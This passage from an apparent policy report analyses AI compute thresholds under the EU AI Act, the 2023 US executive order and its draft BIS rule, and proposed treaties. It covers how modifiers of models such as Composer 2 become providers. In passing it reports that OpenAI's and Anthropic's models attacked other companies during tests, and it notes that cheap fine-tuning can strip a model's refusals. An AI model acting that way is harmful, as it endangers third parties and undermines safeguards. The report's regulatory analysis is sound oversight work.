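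The notice requirement also applies to open-source models. Recital 112 calls early information "especially important" for them because the Act's safety measures may be harder to apply after release. A provider cannot recall parameters that others have downloaded.

The exemption weakens one check on the threshold. An open-source provider that estimates its compute at slightly below 10^25 operations need not keep the technical documentation the Commission could use to verify that estimate, so the Commission would need other information to challenge it.

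### Fines and other powers since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine providers for ignoring it only since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The same limit applies to providers that give misleading answers to a formal request for information or refuse access to a model for testing.

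The fixed sum of €15 million is the maximum fine for every company with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 million, that is one and a half times its annual turnover, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion faces at most €600 million. The Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. A small provider that misjudged a borderline estimate would therefore be unlikely to pay the maximum, though the Act does not rule it out.

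The Commission can also require a provider to change a model or withdraw it from the market. It says it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use these powers where discussions are not enough.

Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2027 deadline applies to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations.

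### The position in December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as EU representative for model providers, says that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties.

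Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal discussions. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Arab48 noted that a request alone does not establish a breach. None of these accounts mentions a provider that failed to notify.

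Almost nothing about the notices is public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but sets no date for the first version. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public official list, no official figure for notices received, no announced designation, and no published decision on a provider's argument for an exception. The European Commission says only that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025. Some models must already be in the systemic-risk class, since the AI Office sent their providers additional questions, but outsiders cannot tell which ones entered it through a notice.

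There is little evidence on how well providers cooperate. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that an AI Office official had found some smaller providers open and larger ones hesitant to share information. The official was talking about compliance in general, including the training-data summaries, so the remark doesn't show that large providers were withholding notices.

The threshold is still 10^25 operations. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April, according to Bertuzzi (2026), experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change Articles 51 and 52. No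 revised version of the July 2025 guidelines appears to be public, so 10^23 operations remains the test for a general-purpose model.

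## People who modify or reuse someone else's model

Many developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone with enough chips can download them and continue the training. Someone who does this is a downstream modifier. Most companies that use AI only build a finished model into a product. Under EU law, either kind of company can become the model's provider and may then have to notify the European Commission.

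The AI Act does not specify how much a developer must change a model for it to count as a new one. One recital mentions that developers may fine-tune models "into new models", and another limits a modifier's duties to the modification. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible after a modification, and suggests that companies deal with this in their contracts. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a rule, but it is the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could adopt a different one.

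### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. By this test, a company that modifies a model trained with 9 × 10^23 operations becomes a provider if it uses 4 × 10^23 operations, but not if it uses 2 × 10^23.

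The Commission chose a fraction because the compute a modification takes depends on the size of the model. A fixed threshold would cover people who make small changes to large models and miss people who overhaul small ones. With a fraction, the parameter count cancels out, so the test is roughly whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about five trillion tokens.

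The AI Office first proposed fixed thresholds. Under the draft in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), a modifier would become a provider after adding about 3 × 10^21 operations. A modifier who added about 3 × 10^24 operations to a model already classed as a systemic-risk model would become a provider of a systemic-risk model.

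The final guidelines keep fixed numbers only as a fallback for a modifier who cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model. The table shows the cost of reaching the threshold, assuming, as before, H100s at 40% utilisation and $2.35 an hour.

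| Original model | Operations a modifier can add before becoming a provider | Cost | Notice to the Commission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 | $54,000 | No |
| Unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | $54,000 | No, unless the total passes 10^25 |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 | $3.3 million | Only if the total passes 10^25 |
| Just over 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.4 million | Yes |
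| Unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.4 million | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 | $22 million | Yes |

The two fallback figures differ by a factor of a hundred, and a modifier who does not know the original model's compute may also not know which figure applies, since there is no public list of systemic-risk models. Not knowing the compute can also make the modifier a provider much sooner. Suppose the original took 5 × 10^24 operations but its developer disclosed too little for anyone to estimate that. The modifier would become a provider after using $54,000 worth of computing, although a third of the original's actual compute would cost about $2.7 million.

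The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but it cites no tests of models before and after modification. Compute is also a poor guide to some changes that matter for safety. A short round of fine-tuning could teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original. The guidelines' general principle would cover whoever did this if the systemic risk changed significantly, but the indicative test would not.

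### What a modifier has to do

Most modifiers who meet the one-third test have few duties. Their technical documentation need only describe the modification, and their copyright policy and public summary need only cover the data they added. Modifiers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden, but it doesn't give numbers for either group.

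The duties are much heavier if the original is a systemic-risk model. The modified model is then also classed as one, and the modifier must notify the Commission within the usual two weeks and estimate the compute used for the modification. The AI Office's draft would have required the modifier to assess the modified model's risks afresh, using whatever information it had about the original. The reason, according to the final guidelines, is that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large modification.

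It can be unclear who counts as the modifier when a company lets customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its parameters. The European Commission decides such cases individually and says that control over the parameters may be an important factor, which suggests that the company running the service could count as the modifier. A contractor that modifies a model on the original provider's behalf is not a downstream modifier, and the compute it uses is added to the provider's total.

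### Adding less and reporting more

The rule has an odd result for models just above the threshold. A modifier who spends about $5.5 million on computing to add 3.4 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 10^25 has to notify the Commission, but a developer who spends nearly three times as much to train a new model with 9 × 10^24 operations does not.

This has a reasonable defence. The modifier's finished model contains the results of 1.34 × 10^25 operations, and its starting point was already in the class that the Act treats as dangerous. The new model is probably less capable. The result looks strange only if the notice is meant to reflect the notifier's own effort, and Article 51 concerns the model's capabilities.

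The comparison reverses for originals that took more than 3 × 10^25 operations, because a third of their compute exceeds 10^25. Someone who knew that Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 operations could add 1.2 × 10^25, more than enough to require notice of a new model, without becoming a provider. If Meta had disclosed too little for anyone to estimate the figure, the same modifier would have to use the fallback of 3.3 × 10^24, and would far exceed it and become a provider. The defence based on capabilities fails here because the model is the same and only the modifier's knowledge differs.

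### Models that cross 10^25 in someone else's hands

A modifier can also start from a model below 10^25 operations and take it past that figure. Under the AI Office's draft, the modifier then had to meet the systemic-risk duties if the original's compute and its own added up to more than 10^25 operations, provided it knew or should have known the original figure. The reason was that nobody would have assessed the original for systemic risk.

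The final guidelines drop this rule from the section on modifiers, but it still partly applies because a provider's total includes the computing used to produce any parameters it starts from. For example, a company that adds 5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 6 × 10^24 meets the one-third test and becomes a provider. The total for its model is 1.1 × 10^25 operations, so it must report the model.

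A modified model can exceed the 10^25 threshold without anyone having to report it if the modifier uses less than a third of the original model's training compute. Someone who adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25 but does not become a provider. The original provider has nothing to report either, because its own total hasn't changed. This can happen only if the original took more than 7.5 × 10^24 operations, so the gap is narrow for a single modification. But the guidelines don't address a chain of modifiers. If four companies in turn each add 30% to the training compute of the model they receive, the last version has almost three times the original's compute, and on one reading none of the four is a provider.

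### Composer 2 and the AI Office's assumption

In an April 2025 draft, the European Commission wrote that the AI Office "assumes that, as of today, few or no modifications meet" its proposed threshold of 3 × 10^24. It also assumed that no modification had significantly changed systemic risk. The draft included no survey to support either assumption. The July guidelines were a little more cautious and said that few modifications might meet the one-third test at present.

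By March 2026 there was a strong candidate in Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor compared several base models and chose Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It continued pre-training Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset of mostly code, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

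Moonshot's reports give enough information to estimate the base. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters, which Moonshot pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives 3.0 × 10^24 operations. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports pre-training on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, which adds 2.9 × 10^24 operations. The total is about 5.9 × 10^24, not counting any training after pre-training. On that estimate, Kimi K2.5 is a general-purpose model below the threshold for systemic risk.

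Cursor has said that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, so Cursor would have added about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used. Cursor puts its own share at 85% for the next version, Composer 2.5, and its *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the base was the same. The table combines these shares with two estimates of the base's compute. The lower estimate leaves out the original Kimi K2 training, in case Cursor's figures did too.

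| Model | Base | Cursor's addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2, lower estimate | 2.9 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5, lower estimate | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

All four totals exceed 10^25, and all four additions exceed the 3 × 10^24 that the AI Office thought few or no modifications had reached. These estimates are rough because Cursor's shares may refer to chip-hours or money instead of operations, and may include failed experiments, which the guidelines exclude. On the lower estimate for Composer 2, the total would fall below 10^25 if Cursor had overstated its addition by only about 20%. The addition would fail the one-third test only if Cursor had overstated it ninefold.

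That conclusion also holds despite an ambiguity in the definition of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only computing that directly updates the parameters, which may exclude the computing used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor updated all the parameters and never trained on the same prompt twice. If it generated and trained on each token once, leaving out generation would cut the reinforcement-learning total by roughly a quarter.

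Cursor could still argue that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model because the company specialised it entirely in coding, but the argument doesn't look strong. The AI Office's draft guidelines would have helped, as they suggested that a model trained only on code might fall outside the definition because it could do little else. The final guidelines omit that example and count code as text. The example also fits Composer poorly, since Cursor started from a general model that Moonshot had trained on text and images, and Composer can also answer questions, write plans and search the web.

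So the AI Office's assumption about size is probably out of date. Composer belongs with the models that cross 10^25 during modification. It does not show that anyone has heavily modified a model that was already in the systemic-risk class, the case for which the draft's figure of 3 × 10^24 was set. Whether Cursor has notified the Commission is not public.

Such a modification, at 1.8 × 10^25 operations, costs about $29 million at the rental price used above, which is modest by industry standards. Synopticon Research, an unsigned website, estimates that Cursor spent between $26 million and $35 million on top of the $8.8 million that Moonshot spent on Kimi K2.5. The site seems to have converted operations into dollars in much the same way, so its estimate does not independently confirm the $29 million figure.

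Cursor says it trains Composer on real users' interactions and releases improved versions several times a day. The guidelines exclude the computing used to answer users but include the computing used to produce private training data, so the rules conflict when an answer later becomes training data. A modifier that trains and releases continuously also has no obvious date on which to finish its compute estimate.

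This route may not stay attractive to Cursor. The company says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor and its partner would be ordinary developers of that model, so the one-third rule would not apply.

### Companies that only build a model into a product

Companies that pass on or use a model without changing it are usually not its provider. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's operator. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, so a company that later resells the same model is not doing so. If a developer supplies its model to a company in the EU that builds it into a product, the developer is the model's provider, and the other company is at most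 the provider of the product, with separate duties.

Suppose an American developer licenses a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the app is, and normally treats the American developer as the model's provider, even if the developer has never done business in Europe. But if the developer has "excluded, in a clear and unequivocal way, the distribution and use of the model" in the EU, including its use in products meant for the EU, the Canadian company becomes the provider.

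This is the clearest example in EU law of an uninvolved party. The Canadian company need not have trained anything, and its own compute does not have to meet the one-third test or any other minimum. If training the model took more than 10^25 operations, the company appears to owe the Commission a notice and to take on the other systemic-risk duties. The guidelines call the company the provider but do not explain how it should meet these duties. The fallback figures are for modifiers, so they do not help a company that cannot find out how much compute was used to train the model. The notice period is also hard to apply, because the two weeks would normally start before the company had anything to do with the model.

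If the company uses the model through an online service, it may not have the model's parameters. It would have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen. The rule that limits a modifier's duties to the modification doesn't apply to a company that hasn't modified the model. It also couldn't rely on the open-source exemption, because a licence that bars use in the EU restricts who may use the model, which fails the Commission's conditions for open source.

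The Commission's reason for the clause is that every general-purpose model used in the EU should comply with the Act. Without the clause, a developer could disclaim the EU market, and customers elsewhere could still sell products there with nobody answerable for the model. An integrator who knows of the exclusion can avoid becoming the provider by choosing another model or staying out of the EU. But the clause does not require that the integrator knew, so a company that buys a model through a reseller and never sees the original terms could become a provider by accident. The Commission does not appear to have applied the clause to anyone so far.

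### How US state laws assign the total

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, also adds up computing across stages. The count toward its threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Under this provision alone, anyone who made a trivial change to a model above 10^26 operations would have a frontier model of their own.

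The definition of a frontier developer covers a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, a company that adds 10^24 operations to another firm's model of 1.2 × 10^26 is not a frontier developer, because it did not use 10^26 operations itself.

The Californian wording is less clear when two firms contribute substantially. Suppose one firm trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another adds the same amount. The finished model is above the 10^26 threshold, but neither firm has used that much computing itself. If only a firm's own computing counts, neither is a frontier developer. If the original run also counts toward the total of whoever modifies the model, the second firm is one. Under the EU guidelines the second firm would be a provider, since it added as much as the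 original developer used. Composer 2.5 does not raise this question in California, because even the higher estimate of its total, 3.9 × 10^25 operations, is well below 10^26.

A developer can also benefit from another model's training by distilling a smaller model from its outputs. The EU count then includes the compute used to generate the outputs, if they stay private, but not the compute used to train the larger model. For example, a model with 30 billion parameters might be trained on five trillion tokens generated by a model with 400 billion parameters. Training the smaller model takes about 9 × 10^23 operations and generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24, for a total of 4.9 × 10^24. If the larger model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, none of them count towards that total, whereas a developer that continued training the larger model would have to include all of them once it became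 a provider.

New York's legislature tried to address this in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version covered models above 10^26 operations whose computing cost more than $100 million, and any model distilled from one of them at a computing cost of more than $5 million. At $2.35 an hour, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 operations, close to the EU's fallback figure for modifying a systemic-risk model.

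The clause had a narrow effect because the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A small company that spent $6 million distilling a large model would have had a frontier model but no duties. The clause mainly prevented large developers from releasing distilled versions of their own models outside the rules. New York has since amended the act, basing its definitions on California's, and whether and when a distilled model counts as a frontier model will depend on the amended text.

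## The 2023 US reporting order and the owners of large computing clusters

EU law requires a notice only from someone who develops, modifies or supplies a model. The 2023 US order, Executive Order 14110, also covered those who only owned a large computing cluster. The order lasted less than fifteen months, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have carried it out.

### Reports on models and reports on machines

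Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports about AI models and computing clusters. Companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showed an intent to develop one, were to report their training plans, who owned and held the model's parameters, how they protected the parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

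The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. It left the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

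The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. At the rental price used earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $163,000, which a university laboratory could afford. But it is unclear whether a model trained only on genetic sequences has learned from "broad data", and it may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The order did not settle whether such a model had to meet the definition as well as the threshold.

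The duty to report clusters extended beyond companies to individuals and organisations of any kind. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The interim threshold applied to machines in a single data center, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

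Under the order, a company that used a qualifying cluster only to run finished models would have had to report, but a developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations on a smaller cluster would not.

However, the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, so owners had nothing to file until the department asked. On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Cluster owners with no such project do not seem to have received it. Commerce therefore appears not to have required reports from them before September 2024, when it proposed a rule that would have applied the duty to all of them.

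### How many chips reach the line

A cluster needs about 101,000 H100 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second at the chip's peak 16-bit speed, or about 50,600 at its 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. The order did not specify a precision, so an owner of 70,000 H100s could have concluded either that it had to report or that it did not. The order's phrase "theoretical maximum" favours the 8-bit speed and so the lower chip count.

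Nvidia also quotes a speed twice as high again for calculations that skip zeros, a technique called sparsity. At that speed, about 25,000 H100s would have reached the threshold. The 2024 draft excluded this figure by measuring speed "without sparsity", but it did not specify a precision either.

The cluster threshold roughly matches the one for models, because a cluster near the threshold could train a reportable model in a month or two. This gives the government a reason to know where such clusters are. The match weakens over time because the threshold is a computing speed, which takes fewer chips to reach as chips get faster. With chips four times as fast as the H100, an owner would need only a quarter as many chips to reach it.

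### The draft rule of September 2024

Under the department's existing survey rules, the government first chooses whom to ask. Nobody had to respond until the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a survey, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explains in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*. Under the draft, published in the Federal Register (2024), every owner of a large cluster would have had to work out whether its machines qualified and, if so, report without being asked.

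The draft applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual in the United States. Its definition of companies included universities and research centers. The location of the cluster did not matter, so an American company would have had to report a cluster it owned in Norway. A foreign corporation that directly owned a cluster in Texas, without an American subsidiary, does not clearly fit the definition.

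BIS also proposed to change which clusters counted.

| Condition | 2023 order | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location | One data center | No condition |
| What the owner does | Acquires, develops or possesses | Acquires, develops or comes into possession |

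The higher network figure would have excluded some clusters with slower connections, which are less suited to a single large training run. Dropping the single-site condition would have brought other clusters in. For example, if a company has 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings, neither building reaches 10^20 at 16-bit speed, but together they do. Under the draft, they could have counted as one cluster if the link between them was fast enough, so splitting a cluster between buildings would no longer have been an easy way around the rule. But the draft still required "data center networking", and BIS did not explain whether a cable between two sites would count.

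Notices were due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and each had to list the qualifying activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one.

The questions had to cover training plans, parameters, red-team results, and other safety or national security concerns, all topics written with model developers in mind. A company that only rented out its machines would have had little to say about most of them. The required topics did not include the location and total capacity of clusters, which the order had specifically called for, although BIS could have added questions about them.

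On models, the draft was broader than the order in one respect, because it covered "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. A developer would have had to report even a weather model trained above that threshold, whereas the EU's rule for general-purpose models leaves such models out. This may have been unintentional, since BIS refers elsewhere in the draft to training runs for dual-use foundation models.

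The draft also only partly settled how to treat fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that the order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward 10^26, and they recommend counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. BIS defined training to include fine-tuning but applied the threshold to a "run". If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for later fine-tuning, the rule would apply only if the two stages counted as one run.

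### What the public comments said

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected them to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) disputed the 5,000-hour figure in October 2024.

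Dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies gives about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report. All three groups called this too low, citing their members' experience, but none offered its own figure. The Chamber treated 333 hours as the most that BIS expected any company to spend, but it is the average if all 15 companies file. If only five filed, the same total would average 1,000 hours each.

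The Chamber listed the staff who would have to contribute, including people who manage computing infrastructure, build and test models, forecast customers' computing needs and give legal advice. Much of that work concerns models, so a cluster owner with no models would have had less to do. But a cloud company decides which clusters to build by predicting how much computing its customers will want, so a duty to report plans six months ahead would have put commercial forecasts into a government filing.

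All three groups also asked whether an owner would have to report the same cluster again every quarter. BIS had partly answered this in its explanation of the draft, where it wrote that companies would keep filing as long as they met the reporting requirements, with a brief notice if nothing had changed. But the proposed regulation itself applied when someone acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster, and keeping a cluster is none of these. On a literal reading, a company that bought a cluster would have reported it once, affirmed for the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report, and then stopped filing while still owning it.

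CCIA proposed that owners instead confirm that a cluster they had already reported was still operating. This seems better for both sides, since the government would keep an accurate list and owners would send only a line or two.

SIIA also worried that companies would have to report similar information to several governments. It asked BIS to align its questions with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which was then being drafted. Alignment would help developers but do little for cluster owners, because Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act impose no duties on them.

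None of the three groups discussed landlords, customers who rent a whole cluster, or scientific computing, though the draft raised problems for all of them because BIS did not define "possession". A landlord who provides a building and electricity for a tenant's machines probably does not possess the cluster. But if a company buys 101,000 H100s and leases them all to one customer for three years, the company has acquired a cluster and the customer has arguably come into possession of it. Both might have had to report the same machines, because the draft did not allow one report to cover both.

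A supercomputer for climate research would also have counted if its theoretical speed "for AI training" was high enough. The phrase is more naturally read as describing a speed, which does not depend on how the owner plans to use the machine, although an owner could have argued that the machine was not for AI training. The size of the threshold helps explain the commenters' silence. If BIS was right that only large technology companies exceeded it, no university would have had to file anything in 2024. SIIA's concern about the burden on start-ups looks weak for the same reason, although BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow unless the department updated the thresholds.

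The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that it is often unclear who owns or possesses an open-source model, particularly if many people built it together informally. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot tell the government who possesses them, because anyone may have downloaded a copy.

Other commenters wanted the government to receive more information. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, supported quarterly notices and six-month plans. MIRI (2024) considered reporting less often than every six months insufficient, while CCIA and SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year, so reporting twice a year was within the range all three accepted. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted BIS to request extra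 reports between quarters in case of sudden breakthroughs. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also recommended a voluntary channel for company staff and third parties, which would let people outside a project share what they know without putting a duty on them.

CCIA and SIIA also asked for a safer way to file reports than email. SIIA warned that an intruder who got into an inbox could find both an encrypted attachment and the message containing its password. Cluster owners also face a physical risk, since the reporting order covered the locations of the country's largest clusters.

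### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed a law requiring these reports, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president take steps to ensure that American industry can supply what national defense requires. It also lets the president require any person to submit reports needed to administer the Act, and this power explicitly covers studies of whether industry can support national defense.

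In the 2024 draft, BIS connected this power to AI by arguing that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and that dual-use foundation models could make these products much better. BIS said the government therefore needs to know how many companies are developing such models or have the hardware to develop them, in case it has to encourage more development. It also needs to know whether the models are reliable and secure, because a faulty model in military equipment could kill people, and what dangerous abilities they have, so that it can prepare for adversaries who use them.

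Opponents of the order argued that Congress had passed the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise AI developers. The wording of the Act offers some support to both sides. It allows the president to obtain information "by regulation", which supports a standing rule, and its definition of national defense includes homeland security. But a study of industry normally ends, whereas the draft would have required quarterly reports indefinitely. Some of the questions, such as whether a model could copy itself, also look more like safety supervision than a survey of suppliers.

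BIS's legal position was stronger because the order required only information. Requiring anyone to pass a test or obtain permission before training a model would have been much harder to defend under the same provision. SIIA did not challenge the use of the Act in its comment, but it asked BIS to collect only records narrowly tailored to "national defense" concerns. The law firm Covington & Burling noted that the government's reasoning could have serious implications for government contractors.

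The Defense Production Act offers a better justification than risk does for requiring reports from cluster owners. A government that wanted to know how much AI computing the country could call on in an emergency would count the capacity of every large cluster, whether or not its owner trains models. That capacity is a poor guide to whether the owner will build a dangerous model. However, a survey of industrial capacity could rely on a list of clusters compiled once a year, and it gives little reason to ask owners about red-team tests.

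### The revocation and what remained

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule for courts to review. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Because the draft rule cited the order as part of its legal authority, it could not have gone ahead in the same form.

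Pistillo and Villalobos wrote at the end of 2024 that no known model had passed 10^26 operations. If they were right, the order's main threshold had not applied to any finished model when the president revoked the order, although companies already had to report their plans.

Because the revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, Commerce can still send mandatory surveys to companies it selects, as it did in January 2024, and could in principle send one to cluster owners. California and New York used the same threshold of 10^26 operations in laws they passed in 2025, but they apply it to people who train models, and neither state copied the duty on cluster owners.

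### Proposed treaties and the sixteen-chip limit

Some proposals for international agreements would put far smaller owners under supervision. The most detailed one covered here is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from advancing toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal.

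Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. The table compares their proposal with the 2023 order, using that hardware price and the earlier rental price of $2.35 an hour at 40% utilisation.

| | 2023 order | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster threshold | About 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speed | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
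| Price of the chips | $3.2 billion | $500,000 |
| What the cluster owner must do | Report it | Keep the chips in a monitored facility |
| Lowest threshold for general models | 10^26 FLOP, about $163 million | 10^22 FLOP, about $16,000 |
| What the developer must do | Report the model | Get approval and accept monitoring |
| Ban on training | None | Above 10^24 FLOP, about $1.6 million |

The agreement goes well beyond a notification duty. Governments would first locate the world's AI chips, using mandatory reports from owners, sales records, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips to check whether operators were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips would later reduce the need for inspections.

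Their main reason is that they expect superintelligence to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it, and they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They set the training thresholds low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and setting them too high could be catastrophic. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same amount of compute each year. They note that some models close to the frontier took only slightly more than 10^24 operations, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24.

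*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that those who hold the computing hardware report their AI computation to a national agency and to a new international one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The hardware would later send its usage figures directly to the international agency, which could lower the legal limit on computation as algorithms improved.

One objection to these rules is that they would reach ordinary owners. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a hospital group with 24 H100s in three servers would have to move them to a monitored facility and give inspectors access, even if it had never trained a model and only ran a finished one on patients' records. A university course in which students train a small model could need international approval for a run that costs $16,000 and uses a tenth of the compute in the EU's indicative test for a general-purpose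 model.

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up useful AI capabilities, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will does not yet exist, but argue that continuing the race would be worse. Anyone who shares their estimate of the danger will probably accept the inconvenience to the hospital. For anyone who doesn't, the rule burdens small owners out of proportion to any risk they pose.

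Raising the cluster limit would make the ban on large training runs easier to break. At 40% utilisation, an unmonitored owner would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations with 16 H100s, six months with 160, and about 29 days with 1,000. To exempt the hospital safely, the negotiators would have to allow more training or find a reliable way to tell from outside that its chips were only answering questions. Even under the 16-chip limit, an owner with 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in 18 days without any inspector present.

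## Cloud companies, their customers and investors

A cluster owner knows what machines it has, but some US rules and proposals impose duties that depend on another party's computing. Whoever has the duty must then find out what that party is training. Regulators have tried this with cloud companies, which see part of what their customers do, and with investors, who usually rely on what a company tells them.

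| | Cloud proposal, January 2024 | California's SB 1047, 2024 | Treasury's investment rule | Export rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
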